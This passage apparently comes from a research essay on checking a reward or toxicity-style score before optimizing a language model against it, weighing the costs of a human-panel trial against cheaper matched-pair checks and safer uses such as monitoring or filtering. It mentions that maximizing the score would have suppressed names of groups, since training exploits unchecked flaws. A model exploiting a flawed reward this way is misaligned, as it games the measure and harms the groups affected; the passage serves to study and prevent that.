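Frick and colleagues call full training and human evaluation of every candidate reward prohibitively expensive, and many developers would say the same of the trial above. The panel's 18,000 judgments of nine versions take 150 hours at half a minute per reply. Selecting the best of 64 replies on 2,800 prompts requires about 180,000 replies, compared with the 128,000 that Frick and colleagues sampled to build their training data. These costs are real, but modest compared with those of having to withdraw a public product.

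Most of the expense also comes late, after cheaper checks may already have settled whether to train. Writing the definition takes a day, and the matched pairs take perhaps two. In this case the pairs alone showed that maximizing the score would suppress the names of groups. A developer short of money could have dropped the uncapped runs and the intermediate values of n, and had the panel judge five versions instead of nine.

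Teams that can't run even a trial optimization can still choose a use that needs less evidence, such as monitoring or filtering. A monitor needs a classifier that is right often enough to be worth a moderator's time, and people can overrule it. A filter needs a sound threshold, and it can't push the model toward anything new. Maximizing a score needs the most evidence, because training will exploit differences that nobody has checked. Without the trial, a team has no grounds for assuming that it would have gone well, which is a reason to filter or monitor instead.
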